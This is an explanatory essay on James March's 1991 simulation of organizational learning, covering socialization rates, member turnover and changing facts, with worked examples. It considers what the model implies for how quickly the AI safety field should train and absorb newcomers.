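# Member turnover and organizational learning: March's 1991 model and how fast AI safety should absorb newcomers

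## The question and the terms it needs

Organizational learning is the branch of organization theory that studies how groups gain, keep and lose knowledge. One of its questions is whether a steady arrival of new members damages or improves what a group knows. New members usually know less about the group's work than experienced members, who have to spend time teaching them. But they also bring beliefs the group hasn't shaped, and a few of those will be better than the ones they are about to learn.

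The American organization theorist James March (1928–2018) gave the question its best-known formal treatment in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (*Organization Science*, 1991). The article reports a computer simulation in which an organization's shared beliefs and its members' beliefs shape each other. When the organization taught its members quickly, replacing a moderate number of them with newcomers increased its knowledge, but when it taught them slowly, replacement reduced its knowledge.

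March trained as a political scientist at Yale and worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology from 1953 to 1964. There, with Herbert Simon and Richard Cyert, he helped build a theory of organizations whose decision-makers have limited ability to calculate and unstable preferences, unlike the consistent calculators of classical economics. The simulated people in his 1991 model are limited in a similar way, because they learn only by copying.

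In *Making, Breaking and Following Rules*, Kavanagh (2013) ranked the article seventh among the most cited in management research, based on a Google Scholar search in December 2010. Kavanagh added that few of the people citing it had engaged with the details of the simulation; most had taken up the contrast in its title.

### Why organizations drift towards exploitation

March used both terms broadly. Exploration covers search, experiment, play, discovery and anything else that looks for possibilities an organization does not yet have. Exploitation covers refinement, efficiency, execution and other ways of making better use of what it already has. A baker is exploiting when she finds a way to make her usual loaf ten minutes faster, and exploring when she tries a flour she has never used to see what it does.

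Organizations need both exploration and exploitation, which compete for the same money and time. An organization that only explores spends both on experiments without benefiting from them, and ends up with many half-developed ideas and no particular competence. If it only exploits, it gets very good at something but may never find out that something else was better. Some choices between the two are deliberate, as when a firm divides up its investment budget. Others are implicit in customs that nobody thinks of as choices about exploration, such as how a firm sets its targets or rewards its staff. In March's simulation, the speed at which a group trains its recruits has a similarly hidden effect on the balance between exploration and exploitation.

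March expected organizations that learn from their own experience to lean towards exploitation, because its returns are surer, sooner and closer. A firm that improves a product it already sells can predict roughly what the improvement will earn, and will see the money within a season or two. A search for a new product often earns nothing, and any earnings come years later. By "closer" March meant that the returns go to people nearer to those who put in the money or effort, whether inside or outside the organization; with exploration, the benefit often goes to someone else. He later gave an example in Dong, March and Workiewicz, *On organizing*, an interview recorded in 2013 and published in 2017. He thought Xerox PARC, the copier company's research laboratory, was so inventive largely because Xerox ignored it, and the computer industry benefited more from its inventions than Xerox did.

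The tilt also reinforces itself. How well an activity goes depends on its potential and on the organization's present skill at it, and skill grows with use. In an invented example, performance equals potential multiplied by skill (March claims only that it depends on both). A laboratory has an old method with a potential of 60 and uses it with a skill of 0.9, which yields 54. A new method has a potential of 100, but the laboratory's skill at it is 0.4, so the first trial yields 40. The laboratory therefore goes back to the old method, and practice raises its skill there to 0.95 and the yield to 57. If it had kept using the new method until its skill passed 0.6, it would have done better than the old method ever could. Each decision was reasonable given what the laboratory had seen, but together they left it using the method with less potential. March called this the competency trap, and in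 the interview he named it as his favorite among the traps of learning from experience.

There he advised organizations with little experience to go on to avoid learning too fast, since people who adjust quickly to small amounts of evidence drop good things before they know much about them. He granted that persistence also means sticking with some bad things. He also said that most new ideas are bad and that an organization specializing in them would not last long. The second half of the 1991 article shows that competition can work against exploitation, because an organization trying to finish first among many rivals needs an exceptional performance to win and so can gain from erratic results even if its average falls somewhat. But inside an organization that is simply learning from its own record, March thought the pressure was mostly towards exploitation.

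A group exploits its existing knowledge when it teaches recruits what it already believes. This spreads tested knowledge with little effort, and the recruits benefit. But it also replaces the recruits' differing beliefs, which may have been the group's easiest source of exploration. One cannot tell from ordinary argument which effect is larger.

### What a simulation can and cannot show

March used an agent-based simulation to weigh them. This is a computer program in which simulated individuals, called agents, act on one another and on their surroundings according to formal rules. The program applies the rules repeatedly, and the researcher watches what happens to the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains that the method is attractive because a researcher can change one thing, leave everything else alone,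 and trace the effect on the group. Most such programs involve chance, so a single run means little, and March ran each of his settings 80 times.

A simulation of this kind can show that a stated set of assumptions produces a stated result. One working model in which a group's knowledge rises after experienced people are replaced with ignorant ones is enough to refute the claim that such replacement must always lower what a group knows, because that claim covers every possible group. Writing the program also forces the author to make vague ideas explicit. To model the claim that "newcomers bring fresh ideas", the author has to specify how many of the ideas are right, how long the newcomers hold on to them, and how the rest of the group picks them up.

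The simulation cannot show that any real group meets its assumptions, and this can matter a great deal. For example, March's program contains the true answer to every question on which his simulated people hold beliefs, and it uses those answers to pick the members from whom the organization learns. People in a hospital or a research institute have no such answers, so they have to judge who knows best from reputation, seniority and past results, and they can be wrong. This is one of Kavanagh's main criticisms of the model. Another is that its members always end up agreeing with one another because the rules allow no other outcome. Convergence when nobody leaves should therefore be read as close to an assumption of the model. But March had to run the program to learn how accurate the converged beliefs are and how that accuracy changes with the speed of teaching.

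A "period" in the model is one round of the program's rules and has no length in weeks or years, so we cannot infer from a turnover of 10 percent per period whether a laboratory should replace a tenth of its staff every year. March warned that the levels of knowledge he reported depend on the size of the group, the number of questions and the number of runs, and he claimed only that the shape of the results was general.

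In his closing section, "Little Models and Old Wisdom", March wrote that at best the models "suggest some of the considerations" that bear on the choice between exploration and exploitation. Philosophers of science have since worried about what such models explain, and Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, describes the question as still largely open. Evidence that real groups behave as they do in March's model therefore has to come from laboratory experiments and field studies. More than twenty years after the article appeared, Kavanagh knew of few if any studies that had systematically compared the model with a real organization.

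### Code, socialization, turnover and growth

March used the term "organizational code" for the beliefs, rules and practices that an organization teaches its members. Some of the code is written in manuals and procedures, but much of it is habit, such as how people judge a report, which problems they consider worth a month's work, and whose objections they take seriously. The code can be wrong, but it can also change because the organization learns from its members while they learn from it. March called this process mutual learning, and it is the subject of his model.

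The code and the members learn from each other, and socialization here means only the members' learning from the code. A member is socialized on a question when she replaces a belief that differs from the code's with the code's belief, whether or not the code is right. The socialization rate is the probability that this happens in any one period. The higher the rate, the sooner recruits come to think as the group does.

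In March's model, turnover means the replacement of members by newcomers. Each member has some probability of leaving in each period, called the turnover rate, and a newcomer replaces everyone who leaves, so the group stays the same size. Business statistics on turnover, by contrast, often count only departures.

Growth is a net increase in the number of members. It is easy to confuse with turnover because both bring in newcomers. If ten people leave a group of 100 and ten join, the group has had 10 percent turnover and no growth, and newcomers make up 10 percent of it. If nobody leaves and ten join, the group has grown to 110 with no turnover, and newcomers make up about 9 percent. The first group has lost ten people and what they knew. In the second, the 100 existing members, who used to look after only one another's work, now have ten more people to teach and listen to. Real groups usually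 have turnover and growth at the same time. If ten people leave the group of 100 and thirty join, ten of the arrivals are replacements and twenty are growth, and newcomers make up a quarter of the resulting 120.

March modeled turnover but not growth. His simulated organization has 50 members throughout. He did write that the general pattern of his results is insensitive to the number of members, but that claim covers organizations of different fixed sizes, not one that grows as it learns. Anyone who cites the 1991 article as evidence for or against expanding a group is making an inference that March did not make.

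### A real group of about fifty

March had built an organization himself, as founding dean of the School of Social Sciences at the University of California, Irvine, a new campus that had no staff or students when it recruited him. Stanford GSB's *James G. March, Professor of Business, Education, and Humanities, Dies at 90* (2018) describes the school as an organizational experiment he designed, and the UCI School of Social Sciences' *In memoriam* (2018) credits him with putting his theories into practice there. Kavanagh, who dates March's years at the school from 1964 to 1969, reads the 1991 model as a reflection of them. He drew on about fifteen hours of interviews with March and others who had been there, and returned to the subject in *James March in Irvine* (2020).

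The Irvine school has clear similarities to the model. March hired about 45 people between 1965 and 1968, most of them very young, and by his own account he asked whether a candidate's ideas were interesting and did not mind if they differed from his. He refused to set up departments and placed people from different disciplines along the same corridors. But the simulated organization starts out varied and ends in complete agreement, whereas the school Kavanagh describes began with fairly similar people and broke into factions, even more so after March left. The school also grew from nothing to several dozen people in four years, so it provides little evidence about the effects of replacing members. Its history helps explain why March cared about preserving differences within a group, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model is correct.

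### The AI safety field

AI safety is the work of reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including systems that pursue aims their designers never intended, systems that help people do serious harm, and a gradual loss of human control. The people who do this work include machine-learning researchers and policy specialists at AI companies, universities, charities and government institutes. They have no common employer, but they share something like a code, made up of problems that most of them regard as important, texts that most of them have read, and courses and fellowships that pass both on to newcomers. They disagree about how fast to recruit. Some want more people soon, citing the pace of AI development and the amount of work that nobody is doing. Others worry that the few experienced researchers will spend their time supervising, or that standards will slip. Another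 worry, closer to March's, is that a young field may well be wrong about important things, and that recruits who quickly learn to think as their teachers do will be poorly placed to notice. The field has been adding people as well as replacing them, so a result about turnover applies to this argument only indirectly.

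## How March's model works when membership is fixed

March first modeled an organization that nobody joins or leaves, in a world whose facts do not change. These simulations show how a group can lose the ability to learn from its own members while some of its shared beliefs are still wrong, a problem newcomers might solve.

### What there is to know

The simulated world consists of 30 facts (m in March's notation). At the start of a run, the program independently sets each fact to +1 or -1 with equal probability. The facts have no content, but they resemble answers to yes-or-no questions that don't depend on what anyone believes, such as whether a certain alloy survives a certain temperature.

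The organization has 50 members (n). A member's belief about each fact is +1, -1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The program also draws these starting beliefs at random, with each value equally likely, so a typical member starts out right about ten facts, wrong about ten and without an opinion on ten. The organizational code has its own entry for each fact, and these all start at 0, so members learn nothing from the code in the first period.

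The knowledge score is the number of correct beliefs minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of facts. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, an extension of the model by a researcher to whom March had given his original program, writes it as a sum:

knowledge score = (1/m) × the sum, over all m facts, of (belief × true value)

A correct belief has the same sign as the truth, so it adds 1 to the sum. An incorrect belief subtracts 1, and having no opinion adds nothing. A member who is right about 18 facts, wrong about 9 and has no opinion on 3 therefore scores (18 - 9)/30, or 0.3. A member who is right about every fact scores 1, one who is wrong about every fact scores -1, and random beliefs score 0 on average.

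March himself describes the measure differently, as the proportion of reality that beliefs represent correctly. On that measure, his random beginners would score about one-third, and a person who guessed every answer would score about one-half. Yet March wrote that the beginners have, on average, no knowledge, and he put the level at 0 when beliefs had become no better than chance. Both remarks fit the net score, not the proportion. When everyone has an opinion on every fact, the net score is twice the proportion correct, minus 1, so getting 90 percent of the facts right gives a net score of 0.8. The difference matters when comparing numbers from different authors. For example, *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey, 2018) rebuilds the model from March's description and reports the proportion correct.

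### How the members and the code learn

Two things happen in every period, and both start from the beliefs that members and code held when the period began.

Members learn from the code. When a member's belief about a fact differs from the code's entry, she adopts the entry with probability p1, the socialization rate, unless the entry is 0, in which case she keeps her belief. The program makes a separate draw for each fact, so a member can adopt the code's entry on one fact and keep her own belief on another.

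The code learns from the superior group, the members who know more than it does overall. The program finds the majority view in this group on each fact. If the code already holds that view, its entry stays as it is. If not, the entry changes to the majority view with a probability that depends on the code learning rate, p2, and on the size of the majority:

chance of change = 1 - (1 - p2)^k

Here k is the number of people in the superior group who differ from the code on the fact, minus the number who do not. One can treat each person in this margin as a separate attempt to change the code, with probability p2 of succeeding. Then (1 - p2)^k is the probability that every attempt fails.

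At p2 = 0.1, a margin of one vote changes the code 10 percent of the time and a margin of ten votes changes it 65 percent of the time. At p2 = 0.9, a margin of one vote changes it 90 percent of the time. A slow code is therefore more selective, because narrow majorities seldom change it. March noted in a footnote that the code's effective speed depends on k, and so probably on the number of members, since larger groups can produce larger margins. Rodan tried several organization sizes, each fixed throughout a run, and found that knowledge rose with the number of members and fell with the number of facts.

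March wrote that in the model "neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality." A member can be wrong about a fact for a hundred periods without having an experiment fail or losing a customer, so she can't discover her mistake that way. Members also don't learn from one another, so if one of them has the right answer, a colleague can acquire it only after the code has adopted it.

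All the improvement therefore depends on the program using the true answers to pick the superior group. The program does not separate that group's correct beliefs from its incorrect ones, so the code also copies the group's mistakes. In separate experiments by Chanda and colleagues, the code learned from all members democratically, and how fast members learned made no difference to what the organization knew. March's results about slow and fast socialization depend on some way of giving better-informed people more influence.

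### One period with five facts

A small invented case shows the rules at work. It has five facts and five members, with p2 = 0.5.

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Fact 5 | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | + | + | - | + | - | |
| Code | + | - | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Member A | + | + | - | - | - | 0.6 |
| Member B | + | + | - | - | + | 0.2 |
| Member C | - | + | - | - | - | 0.2 |
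| Member D | + | - | - | + | + | 0.2 |
| Member E | - | + | + | 0 | + | -0.4 |

The code is right about facts 1 and 4, wrong about facts 2 and 5, and neutral on fact 3, so it scores 0. Members A to D score higher and form the superior group. E is not in that group, so E's correct belief about fact 2 has no effect on the code.

On fact 2 the code is wrong. Three superior members (A, B and C) differ from it and one (D) agrees with it, so k = 3 - 1 = 2, and the chance that the code changes is 1 - 0.5², or 0.75. On fact 3 the code is 0 and all four superior members believe -1, which is correct. Here k = 4, so the chance that the code adopts the correct answer is 1 - 0.5⁴, or about 0.94.

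The code is right about fact 4, but A, B and C are all wrong. Again k = 2, so the code will probably replace a correct belief with a false one. On fact 5 the superior group splits two against two, so there is no majority and the code keeps its error. On fact 1 the majority agrees with the code and nothing changes. The most likely outcome, with a probability of just over one-half, is that the code is right about facts 1, 2 and 3 and wrong about 4 and 5, which raises its score from 0 to 0.2.

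Meanwhile, the members have been learning from the old code. A, the best-informed member, differs from it on facts 2, 4 and 5 and is right about two of them. If p1 = 0.9, A's expected score drops from 0.6 to 0.24 in this period, while E's rises from -0.4 to -0.22. If p1 = 0.1, A's expected score drops only to 0.56. In this example, fast socialization helps E, the worst-informed member, but it does the most harm to A, the member the code could learn the most from.

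Fact 5 shows the more lasting harm. Only A and C have the right answer, and at p1 = 0.9 the chance that both drop it in this period is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If they do, the error is permanent, because nobody left in the organization believes the truth, nobody observes reality, and nobody new arrives. At p1 = 0.1 the chance of losing both is 0.01, and the code will probably have another opportunity to learn from them.

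### Why slow socialization ends with more knowledge

By the same reasoning, a member who disagrees with the code still holds her belief after t periods with probability (1 - p1)^t, as long as the code keeps the opposite view. After three periods that probability is 0.001 at p1 = 0.9 and 0.729 at p1 = 0.1. Suppose 17 of the 50 members, about a third, start with the correct answer to a question that the code gets wrong. Three periods later, there is less than a 2 percent chance that any of them still has it if socialization is fast, while about twelve still do if it is slow.

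These rules lead to the inevitable agreement that Kavanagh criticized, because each act of learning removes a difference between a member and the code, and nothing in a closed organization creates new differences. Once everyone agrees with the code, no member's beliefs are more accurate than the code's, so the code and the members can't learn anything more from each other. Beliefs then stop changing, even if many of them are false. On average, this happens sooner when the members or the code learn faster.

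How much the organization knows in the end depends on both rates. March found that slower socialization led to more final knowledge, particularly when the code learned fast, and that this combination produced by far the most knowledge. He explained this as the result of two opposing effects. The code is consistently closer to reality than the average member, so members who adopt its beliefs quickly benefit at first. But the code can learn only from members who deviate from it, and fast learners soon stop deviating. The code then stops improving, so they end up knowing less than they might have.

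Fast socialization does net harm in the model, even though it spreads the code's true beliefs as quickly as its false ones. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, explains that teaching a true belief faster only brings forward an agreement that would have come anyway, while teaching a false one faster removes the dissent that could have corrected the code.

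A faster-learning code led to more knowledge when socialization was slow, but to less when socialization was fast. March reported this without explaining it, but the model's rules suggest a reason. A fast code fills in its blank entries almost at once, often based on a narrow majority, and fast-learning members adopt these early guesses before anyone can correct them. A slow code leaves more entries blank for longer, and because members don't learn from blank entries, they keep their own beliefs on those questions in the meantime.

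Chanda and colleagues published period-by-period figures, averaged over 10,000 runs with p2 at 0.5, that show how poor the code's first guesses are. The code starts blank, so any member with even one correct belief scores higher than it does on the paper's measure. The code therefore learns first from all 50 members, whose beliefs are wrong as often as they are right. After this first update, it was about 40 percent right and 40 percent wrong. From then on, only members who scored higher than the code could influence it, and one period later it was 60 percent right and 32 percent wrong.

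They followed two organizations from there. In one, about seven-eighths of the members were slow learners (p1 = 0.1) and the rest were fast (p1 = 0.9); in the other, the proportions were reversed. At the sixth step the mostly fast organization was slightly ahead, with a code 68.5 percent right against 66.3 percent, and both codes were still wrong about 31 percent of the facts. By the end the mostly slow organization was ahead, having reduced its errors to about 18 percent, while the mostly fast one had reduced its errors only to about 27 percent.

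The final code in the mostly slow organization was right about more than 80 percent of the facts, while the best informed of its 50 founding members, starting with random beliefs, would typically have been right about little more than half. The code can surpass its best founding member because it copies majorities, and a majority can be more reliable than the people in it. Rodan argued that without experimentation a group that learns from its most knowledgeable members can end up no better informed than the best of them was at the start, which would be true if the code copied a single person. If nine people are each right about 60 percent of a set of questions, and their mistakes are independent, their majority view is right about 73 percent of the time. If all nine have taken their answers from the same code, they share its mistakes, and their majority is no better than any one of them.

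Majorities can also magnify error, so March's result depends on his members starting with as many correct beliefs as incorrect ones. Chanda and colleagues overwrote 15 percent of each member's starting beliefs with wrong answers, which left members 28 percent right and 43 percent wrong. After the code first learned from these members, it was 7 percent right and 84 percent wrong. In these conditions, the mostly fast organization ended with about 35 percent of the facts right and the mostly slow one with about 17 percent.

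The paper attributes the reversal to longer exposure to a bad code, because slow convergence gives the code more time to erode the correct beliefs that slow learners still have. Fast socialization became better than slow when starting beliefs were roughly 10 percent worse than random. March's case for slow socialization therefore assumes that members do not, on the whole, arrive with the same misconceptions. A group whose recruits have all read the same mistaken textbook may not meet that condition.

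### Mixing fast and slow learners

March next asked whether everyone needed to learn slowly. He divided the members into fast learners with p1 = 0.9 and slow learners with p1 = 0.1, set p2 at 0.5, and varied the proportions. He compared each mixed organization with a uniform one whose members all learned at the mixed group's average rate. Organizations with more fast learners converged sooner and ended with less knowledge, as the earlier results would suggest. But at any given average rate, the mixed organization ended with more knowledge than the uniform one.

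The average learning rate is a misleading guide to how long dissenting beliefs last. In a uniform group with p1 = 0.5, a belief that contradicts the code survives three periods with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. In a group that is half fast learners (p1 = 0.9) and half slow learners (p1 = 0.1), the average rate is also 0.5, but the average chance of survival is (0.001 + 0.729)/2, or 0.365. After ten periods, the uniform group has kept about 0.1 percent of such beliefs and the mixed group about 17 percent. Slow learners hold almost all of the surviving beliefs. Fast learners lose theirs a little sooner than they would at the average rate, but very few of those beliefs would have lasted anyway.

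After 20 periods, before the organizations had fully converged, March found that slow learners had contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, while fast learners had gained a disproportionate share of the knowledge. When the code adopts a correct belief that a slow learner has kept, she gains nothing on that question, but her fast-learning colleagues pick it up almost immediately. On questions where she is wrong and the code is right, she stays wrong longer than they do. Fast learners benefited from having slow learners around them, but slow learners got no comparable benefit from fast ones.

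The slow learners' disadvantage is temporary. In the runs by Chanda and colleagues with random starting beliefs, the gap in knowledge between the two types fell below one percentage point after 55 steps in the mostly slow organization and after 43 in the mostly fast one. Until then, a member who wants to be right as often as possible does best to accept the code quickly and let others dissent. If everyone does so, the organization converges early and its members all end up knowing less. March saw no obvious reason for an individual to choose to learn slowly among fast learners, and he doubted that members who set their own pace would produce the proportion of slow learners that was best for the organization's code.

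## What turnover does in March's model

An organization with no turnover stops learning once its members agree. Slow learning delays that point, but no member has an obvious reason to learn slowly. March tried another way to preserve some disagreement, which was to replace departing members with newcomers.

### The turnover runs

In each period of these runs, each member leaves with probability p3, the turnover rate. A newcomer with random beliefs, like those the founders started with, replaces anyone who leaves. The best-informed member is as likely to leave as the worst-informed. The code loses nothing when members leave, because its entries are separate from their beliefs.

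At a turnover rate of 10 percent, an average of five of the 50 members leave each period, and the average stay is ten periods. After 20 periods the organization has replaced about 100 members, and only about six of the original 50 remain.

March set the code's learning rate at 0.5 and measured its knowledge after 20 periods across the range of turnover rates, once with fast socialization (p1 = 0.9) and once with slow (p1 = 0.1). When socialization was fast, the code's knowledge was higher with moderate turnover than with none, but fell again when turnover was high. When socialization was slow, the code's knowledge fell as turnover rose. March attributed this loss to inadequate exploitation, meaning that people left before learning much of what the organization already knew.

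The average member's knowledge fell with turnover whether socialization was fast or slow, and March called the effect strong. Members know more the longer they have served, and turnover shortens their service. But when socialization was fast, moderate turnover benefited members who had been there for some time, because it improved the code they learned from.

Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they can improve the code because their beliefs overlap with it less. Long-serving members know a lot, but nearly all of it is already in the code, so the code has little left to learn from them. A newcomer's beliefs are mostly worse than the code's, but occasionally one is better.

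March's simulation leaves out most of what managers worry about when people leave. Walker's (2018) master's thesis, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, which extends the model, lists the usual drawbacks of turnover as recruitment, training, disruption to the work, and lower morale among those who stay. In March's runs, finding and training a newcomer takes no time or money. The runs also leave out the chance to replace poor performers, which Rodan mentions as one of the usual benefits of turnover. So they measure only the effect of exchanging one set of beliefs for another.

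### What turnover changes and what it leaves alone

Turnover replaces socialized members with unsocialized ones. It does not change the socialization rate, although March's introduction of turnover as one of the "alternative routes to selective slow learning" could suggest that it slows socialization down. A newcomer to the fast organization learns as fast as everyone else there, and after one period of teaching she has given up about nine-tenths of the beliefs on which she differed from the code. How much disagreement remains in the group depends on both the turnover rate and the socialization rate.

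One can work out how much if one supposes, for simplicity, that the code does not change. Call the unsocialized share s. It is the fraction of newcomers' original differences from the code that is still present among the current members. A difference survives a period if the member who holds it does not adopt the code's belief, which has probability 1 - p1, and does not leave, which has probability 1 - p3. Newcomers then make up a fraction p3 of the group and bring all their differences with them. So:

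next period's s = (1 - p1)(1 - p3) × s + p3

The share settles where it no longer changes from one period to the next, which gives:

s = p3 / (p1 + p3 - p1p3)

At 10 percent turnover, the formula gives 0.1/0.91, or 11 percent, with fast socialization and 0.1/0.19, or 53 percent, with slow socialization. It applies only to a group of constant size, since a growing group takes in newcomers without losing anyone.

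The same expression appears in an exact result by Jo for a much simpler model with one member and one yes-or-no question. In that model, the code eventually gets the answer right and keeps it. In the long run, the member is right with probability 1 minus half of s, because a member who has not yet learned the code's answer still has an even chance of being right. At 10 percent turnover, this probability is about 95 percent with fast socialization and 74 percent with slow. Turnover therefore reduces the member's chance of being right much more when socialization is slow.

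March stopped his turnover runs at period 20, before a slow organization without turnover would have finished learning. The next table gives the unsocialized share at that point, again with a fixed code and with the founders treated as newcomers who all arrived at the start.

| Turnover rate | Share at period 20, fast socialization (p1 = 0.9) | Share at period 20, slow socialization (p1 = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
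| 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 11% | 53% |
| 50% | 53% | 91% |

Without turnover, the slow organization still has 12 percent of its original differences at period 20, while the fast one has none. Turnover of 10 percent gives the fast organization about as much disagreement as the slow one has without turnover. But the slow organization did not need more disagreement, and with the same turnover it still has more than half of its original differences.

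This lowers its members' average knowledge. Suppose the code's knowledge score is 0.8. Newcomers score 0 on average, so the average member scores 0.8 × (1 - s). At period 20 in the fast organization, 10 percent turnover lowers that average from 0.80 to 0.71, and the code would have to improve from 0.8 to about 0.9 to offset the loss. In the slow organization, the average drops from 0.70 to 0.37.

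### Why newcomers are most useful when half taught

The code learns only from members who score higher than it does, so a newcomer's differences can improve it only if she outscores it. Once the code is fairly accurate, people who have just arrived almost never do. The following calculation, which is not March's, estimates how likely a newcomer is to outscore the code. It again holds the code fixed, this time with 27 of the 30 facts right and three wrong, for a score of 0.8.

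On arrival she differs from the code on about 20 facts, counting those on which she has no opinion. The code is right about 18 of these and wrong about two. To beat it she would need an almost perfect set of random guesses, and the probability of that is about 1.5 in a billion. (If the code were right about only 20 facts and wrong about ten, roughly one new arrival in a hundred would beat it, so untaught recruits can matter early in a run.)

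After one period of fast teaching, she differs from the code on only about two facts and has picked up most of its accuracy on the rest. If she has adopted everything except the code's mistake on one fact, where she arrived with the right answer, she is right about 28 facts and wrong about two. She then scores 0.87, and the code can learn from her. Her chance of outscoring the code at this stage is about 4.7 percent. In about a third of those cases, she has no opinion where the code is wrong, so it has nothing to copy. The chance that she outscores the code and also has a right answer that it lacks is about 3.2 percent.

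The table follows a group of newcomers who arrive together. Turnover is 10 percent, so some of them leave in every period.

| Socialization | Periods of teaching | Original differences left | Chance of outscoring the code | Newcomers still in the organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 100% | 1.5 in a billion | 100% |
| Fast | 1 | 10% | 4.7% | 90% |
| Fast | 2 | 1% | 1.7% | 81% |
| Fast | 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 73% |
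| Slow | 5 | 59% | 0.009% | 59% |
| Slow | 10 | 35% | 0.4% | 35% |
| Slow | 15 | 21% | 2.0% | 21% |
| Slow | 22 | 10% | 4.7% | 10% |

With fast socialization, a newcomer becomes useful to the code after one period and has almost nothing left to contribute after three, so the organization needs a steady supply of new people to always have someone at the useful stage. With slow socialization, she takes about 22 periods to become useful. By then, nine-tenths of the people who arrived with her have left, and March's 20-period run is over.

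The same probabilities give the expected number of members, out of 50, who outscore the code at period 20. Founders count here as members who arrived at the start with random beliefs.

| | No turnover | 10% turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Fast socialization | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slow socialization | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Both effects go in the same direction as March found. Without turnover, the fast organization has nobody left to learn from, and newcomers give it somebody about a quarter of the time. The slow organization without turnover still has its 50 founders, who are just starting to know enough for it to learn from them. By then, turnover of 10 percent has replaced all but six of them with people who mostly still know too little to outscore the code.

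This also suggests that the harm to the slow organization depends on when it is measured. If nobody leaves, its founders eventually agree with the code on everything, and the 2.1 in the table falls to zero. With turnover, the figure stays at about 0.4 indefinitely. Over a long enough run, some turnover should therefore help even where socialization is slow. Rodan ran his simulations for 200 periods and found that a little turnover was better than none at every socialization rate he tried.

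These figures illustrate a mechanism but cannot predict the size of March's effects. In his runs, the code changes as it learns. It also builds its early beliefs from the founders' majority views, so the founders' remaining differences are not a random sample of answers.

The mechanism also relies on a generous rule about who influences the code. If everyone else has converged, they only equal the code's score, so one half-taught newcomer who beats it is the whole superior group. Her 49 colleagues have no vote, so even if they all believe the wrong answer, the margin in favor of change is one vote on each fact where she has a different opinion. At p2 = 0.5, that gives her an even chance of changing the code on that fact.

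The gain from turnover in the model requires an organization that can tell when a newcomer is slightly better informed than its received view, and that will then take her side against near-unanimity. Few workplaces seem to run this way. A recent recruit who disagrees with everybody on one point would usually lose the argument, even if she were right. She might not even raise the point, since she has just accepted her colleagues' word on almost everything else. If a real group can't recognize and adopt a newcomer's better view, turnover leaves it with less knowledgeable members and little in return.

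### When the facts change

In the runs so far, the facts stayed fixed. March also simulated turbulence, in which each fact about the outside world has a probability p4 of reversing in any period, so that what was true becomes false. He set p4 at 0.02 and both learning rates at 0.5. With 30 facts, slightly more than one reverses every two periods on average. He followed the code for about 100 periods, with no turnover in one set of runs and 10 percent turnover in the other.

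Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level, then declined to 0, the score of random beliefs, and fluctuated around 0 from then on. With turnover, it stayed at a moderate level. Walker rebuilt the model with the same settings and found the same contrast.

The decline happens because members of a closed organization converge on the same beliefs, and beliefs that everyone shares stop changing even when the facts change. March noted that the decline begins before complete agreement, as soon as the organization corrects its beliefs more slowly than the facts change. When a fact reverses, a correct belief becomes incorrect, and at p4 = 0.02 the expected score of a fixed set of beliefs shrinks by 4 percent per period. The score halves about every 17 periods, and less than 2 percent of it remains after 100. From then on, a change in the facts is about as likely to make a belief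 true as to make it false.

Newcomers prevent this even though they know nothing about the changes. When a fact reverses, all the members who had it right become wrong, but a third of the people who join afterwards believe the new answer by chance. Some of them still believe it when they have learned enough other facts to outscore the code. Outscoring the code also becomes easier as the code gets worse. A new arrival has almost no chance of outscoring a code that is right about 27 facts, but about one in a hundred would outscore a code that is right about 20. Newcomers therefore have more influence when the code is less accurate, which helps to explain why its knowledge can settle at a moderate level instead of continuing to fall.

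March's model may understate what recruits can contribute in a changing field. Its newcomers know no more about the present than about the past, but a real recruit who has just finished her training may have learned about recent developments that the organization missed.

But the comparison also makes turnover look more necessary than it may be. In these runs newcomers are the only source of new beliefs, so without them the organization cannot correct itself. People in real organizations can notice that a forecast failed or that a method has stopped working, and they can revise the shared view without anyone leaving. The turbulence runs also cover only one socialization rate and one positive turnover rate. They show that 10 percent turnover prevents the decline at those settings, but not which rate is best or whether slow learners benefit as much as fast ones.

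### Who joins and who stays

March attached two qualifications to these results, one of which concerns recruitment. Newcomers in his model arrive with random beliefs, so the organization does not choose them for agreeing with it. He wrote that if recruits were closer to the current code, turnover would be significantly less efficient as a source of exploration. Many organizations do choose such people, intentionally or not, because interviewers who share the code tend to be more convinced by candidates who share it too.

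March reported no runs with selective recruitment, but the fixed-code calculation suggests that the loss from it depends on how closely recruits' beliefs match the code. A recruit who differs from the code on two randomly chosen facts matches it as closely as an ordinary recruit does after one period of fast teaching, and she has the same 4.7 percent chance of outscoring it. An organization with fast socialization would therefore lose nothing by hiring her. But if recruits differ from the code on an average of only 0.2 facts, they match it as closely on arrival as ordinary recruits do after two periods, and the expected number of members who outscore the code falls by about two-thirds.

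So a recruit who agrees with the organization on most questions can still be useful to it if her few differences include questions it gets wrong. An organization that tests candidates on its most contested beliefs could filter out this useful disagreement while still hiring people who seem quite varied in other ways. When the code is poor, as it is early in a run or after many facts have changed, a recruit who differs on only two of its beliefs can correct very few of its errors.

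March's other qualification is that where the facts keep changing, turnover is necessary to keep the organization's code accurate, but each member does better by staying. A long-serving member has had time to learn most of what the code contains, and she keeps learning from it as newcomers improve it. In the slow organization with 10 percent turnover and a fixed code scoring 0.8, a member who has stayed for 20 periods scores about 0.70 on average, compared with 0.37 or 0.38 for the membership as a whole. The best turnover rate for the code may therefore be too high for the average member.

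March expected this to lead people to seek tenure for themselves while restricting it for others. If everyone got tenure, nobody would leave, and the organization would be closed again. If only the established members got it, only recent arrivals would leave, whereas in March's runs everyone is equally likely to leave. In the extreme case, the five people who leave in each period are the five who joined in the period before. Each has had one round of teaching, which in the fast organization is when a newcomer is first likely to know something the code could use. But they leave before the code can learn from them, so the organization has 10 percent turnover and gets almost none of the benefit.

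## Whether the result survives re-implementation and exact analysis

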